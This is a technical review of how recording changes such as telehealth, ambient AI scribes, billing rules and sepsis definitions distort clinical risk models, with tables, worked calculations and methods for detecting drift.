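Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the score flags, which was 48.4% for the 2016 scores. Suppose it had stayed there, with 10% of veterans flagged as before, while the outcome rate fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. The positive predictive value in 2020 would then have been

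$$\frac{0.484 \times 0.0297}{0.10} \approx 14.4\%$$

The actual figure was 14.3%. A lower outcome rate can therefore account for nearly the whole decline without any change in how the inputs were recorded. It also accounts for about 17,300 of the 18,288 additional false positives. The score flags one veteran in ten regardless of how many are hospitalized, so more of the flags are false when fewer veterans are hospitalized.

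The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each year.

| Scores from December | Outcome rate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Value expected from the outcome rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 48.4% | 18.3% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 48.2% | 18.7% | 18.8% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 47.3% | 18.4% | 18.8% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 50.2% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 48.0% | 14.3% | 14.4% |

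The timing also counts against remote visits as the main cause. The largest drop in positive predictive value, from 18.4% to 15.7%, was in the scores from December 2019. Their inputs date from before the pandemic, so the move to telehealth cannot have distorted them.

It isn't obvious why the outcome rate fell by a fifth that winter. The pandemic reached the United States in force only near the end of the 90 days, and even if hospital admissions had halved for the last two weeks, the rate would have dropped by less than a tenth. The data may have started to miss some hospital stays, which would be a change in how the outcome was recorded. The study does not test this, though Kolla and colleagues mention data quality among the general reasons why an outcome rate can change.

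Only the December 2020 scores used inputs from the pandemic. Positive predictive value fell by another 1.4 points that year, and the lower outcome rate explains a little over half of the fall. The rest coincided with a drop in sensitivity from 50.2% to 48.0%, so the score flagged about 3,500 fewer of the veterans who went into hospital or died. If remote care harmed the ranking, the harm should appear in this drop. But the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity runs from −4.9 to +0.3 points, which includes zero, and 48.0% is close to the figure for 2016.

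None of this proves that the missing measurements were harmless. The calculation assumes that the outcome rate fell by the same proportion among flagged and unflagged veterans. If the pandemic made high-risk patients easier to identify in some other way, that could have hidden a loss from poorer records. Measuring sensitivity among veterans with no vital signs recorded in the past year would be a much better test, because any damage from the "unknown" groups would be concentrated there.

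The decline had practical effects whatever its cause. One VA quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, barely changed, from 2.9% for the 2018 scores to 2.8% for the 2020 scores. Over the same period, the share of these palliative care patients who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%, so the measure covered a different mix of patients. "False positive" is a harsh label here, though, because palliative care can help people who are not about to die, and good care may have kept some of them out of hospital.

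### A cancer model that flagged fewer patients

When tests are missing, a model that uses a fixed risk threshold can flag fewer people, which a percentile score cannot do. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines a model of this kind. It predicts death from health records, and clinicians use it to decide which cancer patients may benefit from an early conversation about their wishes for care.

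During the pandemic, the number of patients the model classified as high-risk fell substantially and stayed low. Parikh and colleagues suggest that a drop in laboratory testing at the pandemic's peak may have contributed. Yet neither the model's overall accuracy in ranking patients nor its calibration declined markedly.

If missing tests had lowered the predictions for many patients who were as ill as before, deaths would have exceeded the predictions and calibration would have become clearly worse. It didn't, possibly because the patients who still came to the clinic really were at lower risk, or because the missing tests mattered only for a fairly small group near the threshold. Lowering a patient's predicted risk from just above the threshold to just below it barely affects average calibration, but that patient's doctor no longer gets a prompt.

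The two studies therefore do not prove the case against remote visits. They do show that the same disruption can have very different effects depending on how a hospital's policy turns a risk into an action. In the cancer clinics, the number of alerts fell, and the drop was visible as soon as it happened. At the VA, the number of alerts could not fall, and the problem appeared only when researchers matched scores to outcomes.

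### Notes written from a conversation

An ambient AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient, converts it to text and uses a language model to draft the note. The clinician edits and signs the draft. Before scribes, a finding reached the note if the clinician remembered it and took the time to type it. With a scribe, it is much more likely to be included if somebody says it aloud.

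An AI scribe can make a note longer and still leave things out. The before-and-after study *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that scribe notes were longer in most sections but recorded fewer symptom variables. Doctors often examined patients without describing the results in enough detail for the scribe to summarise them. They had to add these findings by hand, and the final notes still contained fewer of them than before. As in a telephone visit, a missing finding no longer means what it used to, although here the doctor did examine the patient.

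The effect of AI scribes on note length varies by setting. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study that linked scribes to longer notes. But in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, scribe notes were 690 characters shorter after adjustment for differences between visits. A model that uses note length to judge how complicated a case is would therefore err in opposite directions in different departments.

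Scribes also change the vocabulary. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians signed. The drafts often used patients' everyday expressions, and clinicians replaced some of these with medical terms. The wording of the final record therefore depends on how carefully clinicians edit. If they get used to the scribe and edit less, a program that searches notes for medical terms will find fewer of them, and there will be no software update to show when the change began.

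AI-written notes may be worse for some patients than for others. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites research in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers, and warns that mistakes in scribe notes could spread to risk models. The general-practice study found poorer summaries for patients who switched between languages during the visit.

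### More symptoms in the text, fewer depression codes

The best evidence on how real scribe notes affect another model comes from primary care in Massachusetts. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups. The study matched visits with an AI scribe to visits with a human scribe or no scribe by patients' age, sex, race and history of depression. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then scored each note from 0 to 10 on six kinds of psychiatric symptoms.

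| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average note length (characters) | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 | 7,489 |
| Patients' own depression questionnaire (PHQ-9) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o score, negative emotions | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o score, movement and sensation | 2.33 | 1.77 | 1.54 | 1.53 |
| Visits with a depression code | 9% | 12% | 12% | 11% |

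GPT-4o scored AI-scribed notes 31% to 51% higher than unscribed notes from the same period, depending on the symptom, yet patients in the two groups rated their own depression the same. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because human-scribed notes were even longer but scored lower.

The diagnosis codes showed the opposite pattern. Part of the gap may come from imperfect matching, since 17% of the AI-scribe group had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 20% of the unscribed group. After adjustment, the odds of a depression code, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral were still 17% lower with an AI scribe.

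A hospital that adopted scribes could thus see measured depression rise under a model based on notes and fall under one based on codes, with no change in its patients. It would be hard to tell which was more accurate. The scribes may have recorded complaints that busy doctors used to leave out, which would make the higher scores more accurate. Castro and colleagues had no independent measure of the other symptoms, and they could not rule out differences between the doctors who used scribes and those who did not.

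### Diagnoses and billing

Other evidence suggests that AI scribes increase the number of diagnoses recorded. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a Texas cancer practice where documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. They also cite Riverside Health in Virginia, where diagnoses that affect insurers' payments rose by 14%, according to the company that supplied the scribe. They note that this need not be overbilling, because doctors often leave out long-standing conditions.

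Even when the additions are accurate, a model trained on the sparser records can rate a patient as sicker just because the list of illnesses is more complete. If the score is a percentile, uneven adoption would also move patients whose doctors use a scribe up the ranking and equally ill patients of other doctors down.

The most careful study of billing, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), found a small effect. It analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Of 1,565 physicians, 698 adopted a scribe at different times, so it could compare changes among adopters with changes among their colleagues over the same weeks. Billing is measured in relative value units, which reflect the work and cost of a service. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit and saw 0.80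 more patients a week. Together, these came to 1.81 more units a week, a 5.8% increase according to UCSF, and insurers did not reject more claims.

That is worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Less controlled estimates are much higher. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports $1,004 more monthly revenue per provider at one health system, or about $12,000 a year, and HLTH (2026) mentions a vendor that advertises roughly $13,000. HLTH also describes an analysis by the data company Trilliant Health of six large health systems that had adopted scribes. Visits shifted towards higher-paying codes at all six between 2018 and 2024. Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* notes that better documentation could explain the shift.

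Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the adopters in their study provided more care or only recorded it more fully. The difference matters for a risk model because more care might also change patients' outcomes, whereas fuller recording alone would mean that the same outcomes now follow a higher billing code.

Insurers' responses can change the data again. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for the two highest levels of office visit by one level, unless the notes clearly supported the higher one. A model that reads paid claims may then receive a different level for a visit than a model that reads the hospital's own record of it. Dai and colleagues expect more such measures as scribes spread.

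### When other models read the notes

No study appears to have compared the predictions of a risk model in clinical use with patients' outcomes before and after scribes were introduced. The staggered adoption at UCSF would suit such a study well, since the same model could score patients of adopters and non-adopters in the same week.

The closest thing to a controlled test so far is an experiment by Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC, which predate language models, and inserted AI-written summaries of the earlier notes. Other language models then read each altered record and wrote the account of the hospital stay that goes into a discharge summary. To separate the effect of AI text from the effect of added length, they also made versions with the same amount of copied human text or standard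 filler.

Another language model rated the accounts for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. When the AI summaries made up half the record, the main model's accounts scored 0.47 points lower than with copied snippets of human text. That drop was about half the usual variation between two runs on the same record, but all seven models tested produced accounts that matched the doctors' versions less closely.

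The damage came from what the summaries said or left out, not from AI wording. When a language model rephrased copied human notes without changing their content, the accounts were no worse than with the original notes. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which repetitive human-written notes harmed clinical prediction models, so a record can deteriorate in this way without AI.

A second experiment added a single unsupported diagnosis to a note, worded as a possibility. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often occurs alongside the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it seldom does. The model nearly always kept the cautious wording. The usual measures of quality showed no detectable change. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. The model had repeated seven of these, and the clinician thought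 five could lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

This evidence concerns summaries rather than risk scores, and the inserted text was artificial. Such an error would also be harder to trace in a real hospital. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says that some AI scribes do not keep the recording or transcript, so nobody can later compare the note with what the patient said.

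## Sepsis models: payment rules, definitions and the 2020 alert surge

No single test confirms sepsis, the infection-related organ failure that the AI Clinician recommends treatment for, and early signs such as fever and a fast pulse have many other causes. A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders a blood culture to look for bacteria and a test for lactate, which often builds up in the blood of very ill patients. The doctor may start antibiotics before the results arrive. A sepsis model can use these orders as inputs, and researchers use many of the same orders to decide afterwards who had sepsis. If a hospital changes what its doctors order or how its staff bill, both the model's inputs and the outcome it predicts can change, even if the patients do not.

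### Billing codes and Sepsis-3

Researchers label past cases of sepsis in two main ways. The older way uses billing codes. In *Impact of Policies on the Rise in Sepsis Incidence, 2000-2010*, Gohil, Cao and colleagues (2016) counted any hospital stay with an ICD-9 code for septicaemia, sepsis, severe sepsis or septic shock. The newer way uses Sepsis-3, a 2016 international definition that a program can apply to orders, drug records and laboratory results. The table compares the steps in each method, with Sepsis-3 as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

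| Step | Billing codes | Sepsis-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | A doctor writes a diagnosis in the chart, and a coder turns it into a code | A doctor orders a culture, and the patient gets at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after that order |
| Organ failure | The coder adds codes for failing organs, which make the case "severe" | A standard organ-failure score (SOFA) rises by at least 2 points between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection |
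| Time of onset | None | The first moment at which the patient meets both conditions |

Sepsis-3 doesn't depend on coders, but it still depends on doctors' decisions, because a patient can count as a case only if a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics. Two equally ill patients can therefore be labelled differently. *AI Gone Astray* describes a drop in microbiology sampling, which could delay or remove cases without any change in the patients.

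The recorded onset can also come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that gives four hours' warning of Sepsis-3 could therefore still alert a doctor three hours after the average clinician in the study would have started antibiotics.

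### One set of scores, three definitions

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of definition matters. They ran the current version of Epic's sepsis model for almost six months at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, without showing clinicians the scores. They compared the scores from 198,494 visits with each of three definitions of sepsis.

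| Definition | Main use | Cases | Median hours from arrival to onset | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model building | 5,832 | 4.1 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's measure of hospital quality | 2,366 | 5.8 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC's public health surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Sepsis-3 produced about two and a half times as many cases as SEP-1. If a hospital switched from the CDC's definition to Medicare's, its model's AUROC would rise from 0.85 to 0.94 with no change in the model or the patients.

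The last column is the only one that supports the claim in the paper's summary that the model did best on Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on. That column favours definitions with more cases, because random guessing earns a score equal to the share of visits counted as sepsis. The model scored about 8 times that baseline on Sepsis-3, 13 times on SEP-1 and 6 times on the CDC's definition.

Two studies that use Sepsis-3 may still date onset differently. Dutta and colleagues date it from the first culture or antibiotic, while Wong, Currey and colleagues date it from when the patient meets the full definition.

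### How recorded sepsis tripled in California

Payment rules also affect billing codes. Gohil and colleagues studied 31.4 million adult hospital stays in California from 2000 to 2010, a period with three changes in how American hospitals recorded sepsis. In October 2002, ICD-9 gained single codes for sepsis. In October 2003, CMS issued guidance on how to use them. In October 2007, CMS began to pay hospitals more for sicker patients, and sepsis ranked first among the ten payment groups with the largest increases.

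Recorded sepsis rose from 21.1 to 59.9 cases per 1,000 admissions over the decade, although the overall admission rate hardly changed. Gohil and colleagues fitted a trend line that could break at the coding guidance and at the payment change, the same kind of line Ellis and colleagues later used for the ICD-10 switch. When the guidance came out, severe sepsis jumped by 4.0 cases per 1,000 admissions and other sepsis by 1.0. Sepsis did not jump immediately at the payment change, but sepsis already present on arrival rose faster afterward.

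Recorded mortality fell as the number of cases grew. The death rate in severe sepsis dropped by 23 per 1,000 patients at the time of the guidance. Adjusted for age, other illnesses and severity, the odds of death for a patient with a sepsis code were 38% lower after the guidance than in the first period, and 59% lower after the payment change.

Mortality among patients coded with sepsis could fall because care improved or because hospitals gave the code to different patients. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a sepsis code, of whom 30 die, and 1,000 with a pneumonia code, of whom 60 die. Coders then move the 100 sickest pneumonia patients, of whom 15 die, into the sepsis group. The same 90 patients still die, but the sepsis death rate falls from 30% to 22.5% (45 of 200) and the pneumonia death rate falls from 6% to 5% (45 of 900).

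The California records fit this pattern in part. Pneumonia as the main diagnosis fell from 3.7% to 2.7% of stays, while sepsis rose from 1.1% to 4.0%. Even if every missing pneumonia case had been recorded as sepsis instead, that would account for only about a third of the rise. Urinary infections, another common source of sepsis, became more frequent in the records.

Gohil and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the increase to the policies, though not necessarily to deliberate overbilling. They also mention better recognition of sepsis and an international treatment campaign that published its first guidelines in spring 2004. The sudden jump in October 2003 is the best evidence for a recording effect, because illness rarely changes that abruptly across a whole state. The size of the effect is much less certain. They estimate that, without either policy, severe sepsis would have reached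 30.6 cases per 1,000 admissions in 2007 but only 26.7 in 2010, which is inconsistent with a rising trend.

Other studies compare sepsis codes with measures that depend less on coders. In *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding*, coded sepsis rose by 9.7% a year, while the rate of patients with signs of inflammation, such as an abnormal temperature or pulse, fell by 1.8% a year. *Use of explicit ICD9-CM codes to identify adult severe sepsis* found that cases in Spain with an explicit code for severe sepsis or septic shock rose from 13,156 to 30,026 between 2006 and 2011, while cases identified from a combination of other codes rose from 12,652 to 16,748.

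Sepsis coding kept changing after the period Gohil and colleagues studied. According to *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments*, use of the explicit sepsis codes tripled in the seven years after 2011, and a broader code-based count of severe sepsis rose at the switch to ICD-10. *Rising rates of sepsis in England* reports a 7.5-fold increase in sepsis-coded admissions per person between 1998 and 2023, but code counts alone can't show how much of that increase reflects more illness rather than more coding.

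A model trained before October 2003 to predict the risk of death among patients coded with sepsis would have overestimated that risk afterwards, and one trained to predict which patients would get a sepsis code would have predicted too few.

### The original Epic model

More than half of American hospitals use patient record software from Epic Systems, which released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression that gave each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and the University of Michigan set it to alert staff at a score of 6 or more.

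Epic's sepsis model learned from billing codes. According to Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who helped evaluate the model, these codes don't record when sepsis began, so Epic used the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work (Malcom, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them, and the cases they missed counted as patients without sepsis.

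Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. The Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), found 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays from before the pandemic. The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

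The gap between the two results partly reflects the different definitions. The Michigan researchers combined the CDC's criteria with diagnosis codes that had to coincide with signs of inflammation and organ failure, and ignored alerts that came after treatment had begun. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. The model's performance also depends on the patients. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65.

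### Orders as a sign of suspicion

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the model could recognise sepsis before doctors did. It took the highest score from each of 77,582 hospital stays, using three cut-off times. One cut-off included only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture.

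| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Antibiotics were among those inputs.

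The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 probably overstates this reliance, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less information about the patient, with a median of 22 orders on record instead of 79. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Reliance on orders may therefore explain only the difference of 0.06, though neither model was of much use at the earlier cut-off.

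Using an order as an input isn't necessarily a mistake, since the order is already in the record when the model runs. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from using information that arrives later in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and care-team activity performed nearly as well as published models that used full records. They worry that such a model may fail when it runs before doctors have acted, or at a hospital with different routines.

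New order sets could have a similar effect at the same hospital, because a test ordered as part of a prepared bundle can be a weaker sign of a doctor's concern. Among Michigan's patients with sepsis, 38% of lactate orders already came from such a bundle.

### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees and is trained on Sepsis-3 labels instead of billing codes. Each hospital system can tune it on its own past patients. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

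In an early evaluation in the emergency department of a public safety-net hospital, the new version had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the old one (Currey and Tarabichi, 2025, as cited by Dutta and colleagues). Wong, Currey and colleagues then compared both versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the original had one between 0.65 and 0.84. The table gives the results for the new version.

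| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before the first order | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The new version's AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when the team excluded scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. It therefore seems much less dependent on doctors' suspicions than the original. Dutta and colleagues also found no loss on Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. Their AUROC did drop to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, although their discussion reports no significant decline. In the same test, the area under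 the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the test covered a group with more sepsis and isn't comparable with the full sample.

The new version was better than the original at every site when both were tested on the same visits, which is the fairest comparison. Its AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 should not be compared with the original's 0.63, because the recent studies include emergency visits. Many emergency patients go home within hours and are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the new version's AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

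An untuned copy of the new version gave less encouraging results at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUROC of 0.86 with one score per stay. When they compared patients hour by hour on whether they would develop sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. This test is demanding because a model cannot improve its AUROC simply by predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when most sepsis appears. The study also used a shortened organ-failure score in its version of Sepsis-3.

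Since Epic changed the algorithm, the label and the training method together, we can't tell from these studies how much the better label helped. Changes in recording can also still affect the new label. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can make the patient count as a Sepsis-3 case and the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but the sepsis rate did not change after their hospitals introduced the new version. The model also did well at Mass General Brigham, where nobody saw its scores. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift there, though six months is a short time to look for it.

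### The alert surge of spring 2020

The best-known failure of a sepsis model in use involves the original version. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the number of alerts had increased. They counted alerts at hospitals in Michigan, New York, Boston and St Louis and aligned the counts by the date of the first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

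From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Some of that rise would have happened even if the model had treated every remaining patient exactly as before. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, and patients who come in for these are often fairly healthy. In the most extreme case, everyone who left would have been a patient who never triggers an alert. The 953 alerts would then be spread over fewer patients:

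$$\frac{953}{6{,}634} \approx 14.4\%$$

Departures alone therefore cannot raise the share above about 14%. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each week.

| Time | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with an alert | Highest share from departures alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% | |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 9.7% |
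| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 14.7% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | 14.6% |

Patient departures could explain nearly all of the increase in the first two weeks, but at most 5 of the 11 percentage points by the third. The other 6 points, or at least 410 alerts a day, must have come from new patients with higher scores or from rising scores among those who stayed. Michigan's pause came just as these additional alerts were accumulating. The rise occurred at most larger hospitals, while smaller ones varied more.

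### Spurious alerts or sicker patients

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the letter by Finlayson and colleagues, calls Michigan's alerts spurious and argues that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, a hospital patient with a fever and fast breathing might well have had a bacterial infection. In April 2020 the cause was often a virus, but the model still gave these signs the same weight as before.

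Wong, Cao and colleagues instead attribute the higher share of patients with alerts to cancelled operations and sicker patients. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave died or needed intensive care, so high scores could have been appropriate. The researchers add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched, and that many hospitals respond to a sepsis alert as if the infection were bacterial. Singh is an author of both papers.

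The same alert could be correct under one definition of sepsis and false under another. A doctor might order a blood culture for a patient with COVID-19 and failing lungs, and give antibiotics in case bacteria are also present. That patient can meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which would make the alert correct. If "sepsis" means bacterial sepsis, as in the letter's argument, the alert is false.

Deciding between the two accounts would require a fixed definition of sepsis and a count of correct alerts before and during the surge. The 24-hospital study did not evaluate accuracy. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. This is some evidence that the model's ranking did not collapse, but it doesn't show whether a score of 6 still meant the same risk.

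Neither account involves a recording change. In both, a temperature of 39°C is entered in the same field as before, but a different illness is causing it. A recording change could still have contributed. If hospitals began to order cultures, lactate tests or antibiotics routinely for suspected COVID-19, a model that treats such orders as signs of sepsis would have given higher scores to patients who were no sicker than before. To test this, researchers would need to compare orders and scores for equally ill patients before and after March 2020. The published counts cover only patients and alerts, so they do not establish that recording changed in the Michigan case.

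## Detecting and repairing recording changes in prediction models

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan revealed a problem with a prediction model by reporting too many alerts. A hospital can look for such problems much earlier. It can learn of planned changes before they happen, check each value on arrival, compare this month's inputs with older ones, and count alerts. Once outcomes arrive, it can compare them with the predictions. The early checks are fast but reveal little about whether predictions have got worse. Checks against outcomes measure that directly, but sometimes years after the damage began.

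### Notices of planned changes

Somebody usually knows in advance when a large recording change will happen. In the supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a hospital's IT procedures flag every institution-wide change upstream of a predictive model. Before new record software goes live, staff should also review which field supplies each model input. Nurses and doctors should report changes that the IT department may not know about, such as a new note template.

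The check compares each notice of a change with a list of the fields, codes and units that each model reads, and returns the affected models. It is the only monitor that can raise an alert before the first wrong prediction. But someone has to maintain the list, which would have 8,070 entries for Michigan's infection model. Finlayson and colleagues give no figures on how many failures such a routine prevents.

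Notices don't cover changes that nobody thinks of as changes to the records, such as doctors editing AI-drafted notes less carefully than they used to. Even an announced change may not explain a shift in the data that coincides with it. In *EHRtemporalVariability* (2020), Sáez, Gutiérrez-Sacristán and colleagues examined 1.2 million coded observations of 12,000 patients with autism at Boston Children's Hospital. The mix of diagnosis codes changed abruptly in October 1998, when the yearly ICD-9 update took effect, but the update's documented revisions had no apparent connection with the codes whose frequency changed. The team suspects a change of system or protocol but could not identify it.

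### Schema and range checks

A schema is a written description of valid data. Google's engineers established the approach that later automatic schema checks followed. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue that input errors can cancel out any gain from a better algorithm, so engineers should treat data as an asset as important as the algorithm. As Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) summarise the method in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, the schema gives each input a type and loose bounds, such as a rule that an age cannot be negative, and a program tests every incoming row against it.

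A hospital's schema might require temperatures between 80 and 115 in a Fahrenheit column and diagnosis codes from an approved list. If that list had held only ICD-9 codes, the schema would have rejected nearly every new diagnosis on October 1, 2015, the day US hospitals switched to ICD-10.

Missing values need a different rule. More than 90% of the hourly values in the Boston study were missing, so a single blank is not evidence of a recording change. For each input, the program has to calculate the share of patients with at least one value that day. As Boston's wards moved to the new software, the share with a heart rate under item 211 would have fallen from nearly all patients to none.

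Schema checks miss wrong values that look plausible. Results from the more sensitive troponin test would pass, as would many of the British vasopressor doses in the wrong units. Shankar and colleagues, who worked on this problem at Meta, call schema checks necessary but not sufficient, because most systems that use them still have many data faults.

### Comparing the distribution of inputs

A single troponin result may look normal when a thousand of them together do not. Banks have long compared groups of customers in this way, because they have to wait a year or more to learn who defaults on a loan. Their usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define as

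$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (P_j - q_j)\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

Here $q_j$ is the share of people in group $j$ when developers built the model, and $P_j$ is the share now. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2.

Suppose a diagnosis code doubles from 10% to 20% of patients. There are two groups, those with the code and those without:

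$$(0.20-0.10)\ln\frac{0.20}{0.10} + (0.80-0.90)\ln\frac{0.80}{0.90} \approx 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.081$$

The index stays below 0.1, so it triggers no alert. It is much less sensitive to changes in rare codes. The heart attack category that grew by 131.5% at the switch to ICD-10 had contained only 0.88 patients per 10,000, so its index would be about 0.0001.

Du Pisanie and colleagues review several alternatives. The table applies four measures to both examples.

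| Measure | Code doubles from 10% to 20% | Heart attack category grows by 131.5% | Suggested alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Average effect size: each change divided by $\sqrt{q_j(1-q_j)}$, weighted by $q_j$ | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Largest relative change in any group | 1.0 | 1.3 | The user decides |
| Overlap: the share of patients common to both distributions | 0.90 | 0.9999 | None |

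The effect size easily detects the doubled code, but only the relative change detects the shift in the heart attack category. The relative change is also sensitive to very small differences, since one extra heart attack among 10,000 patients would be enough to double that category.

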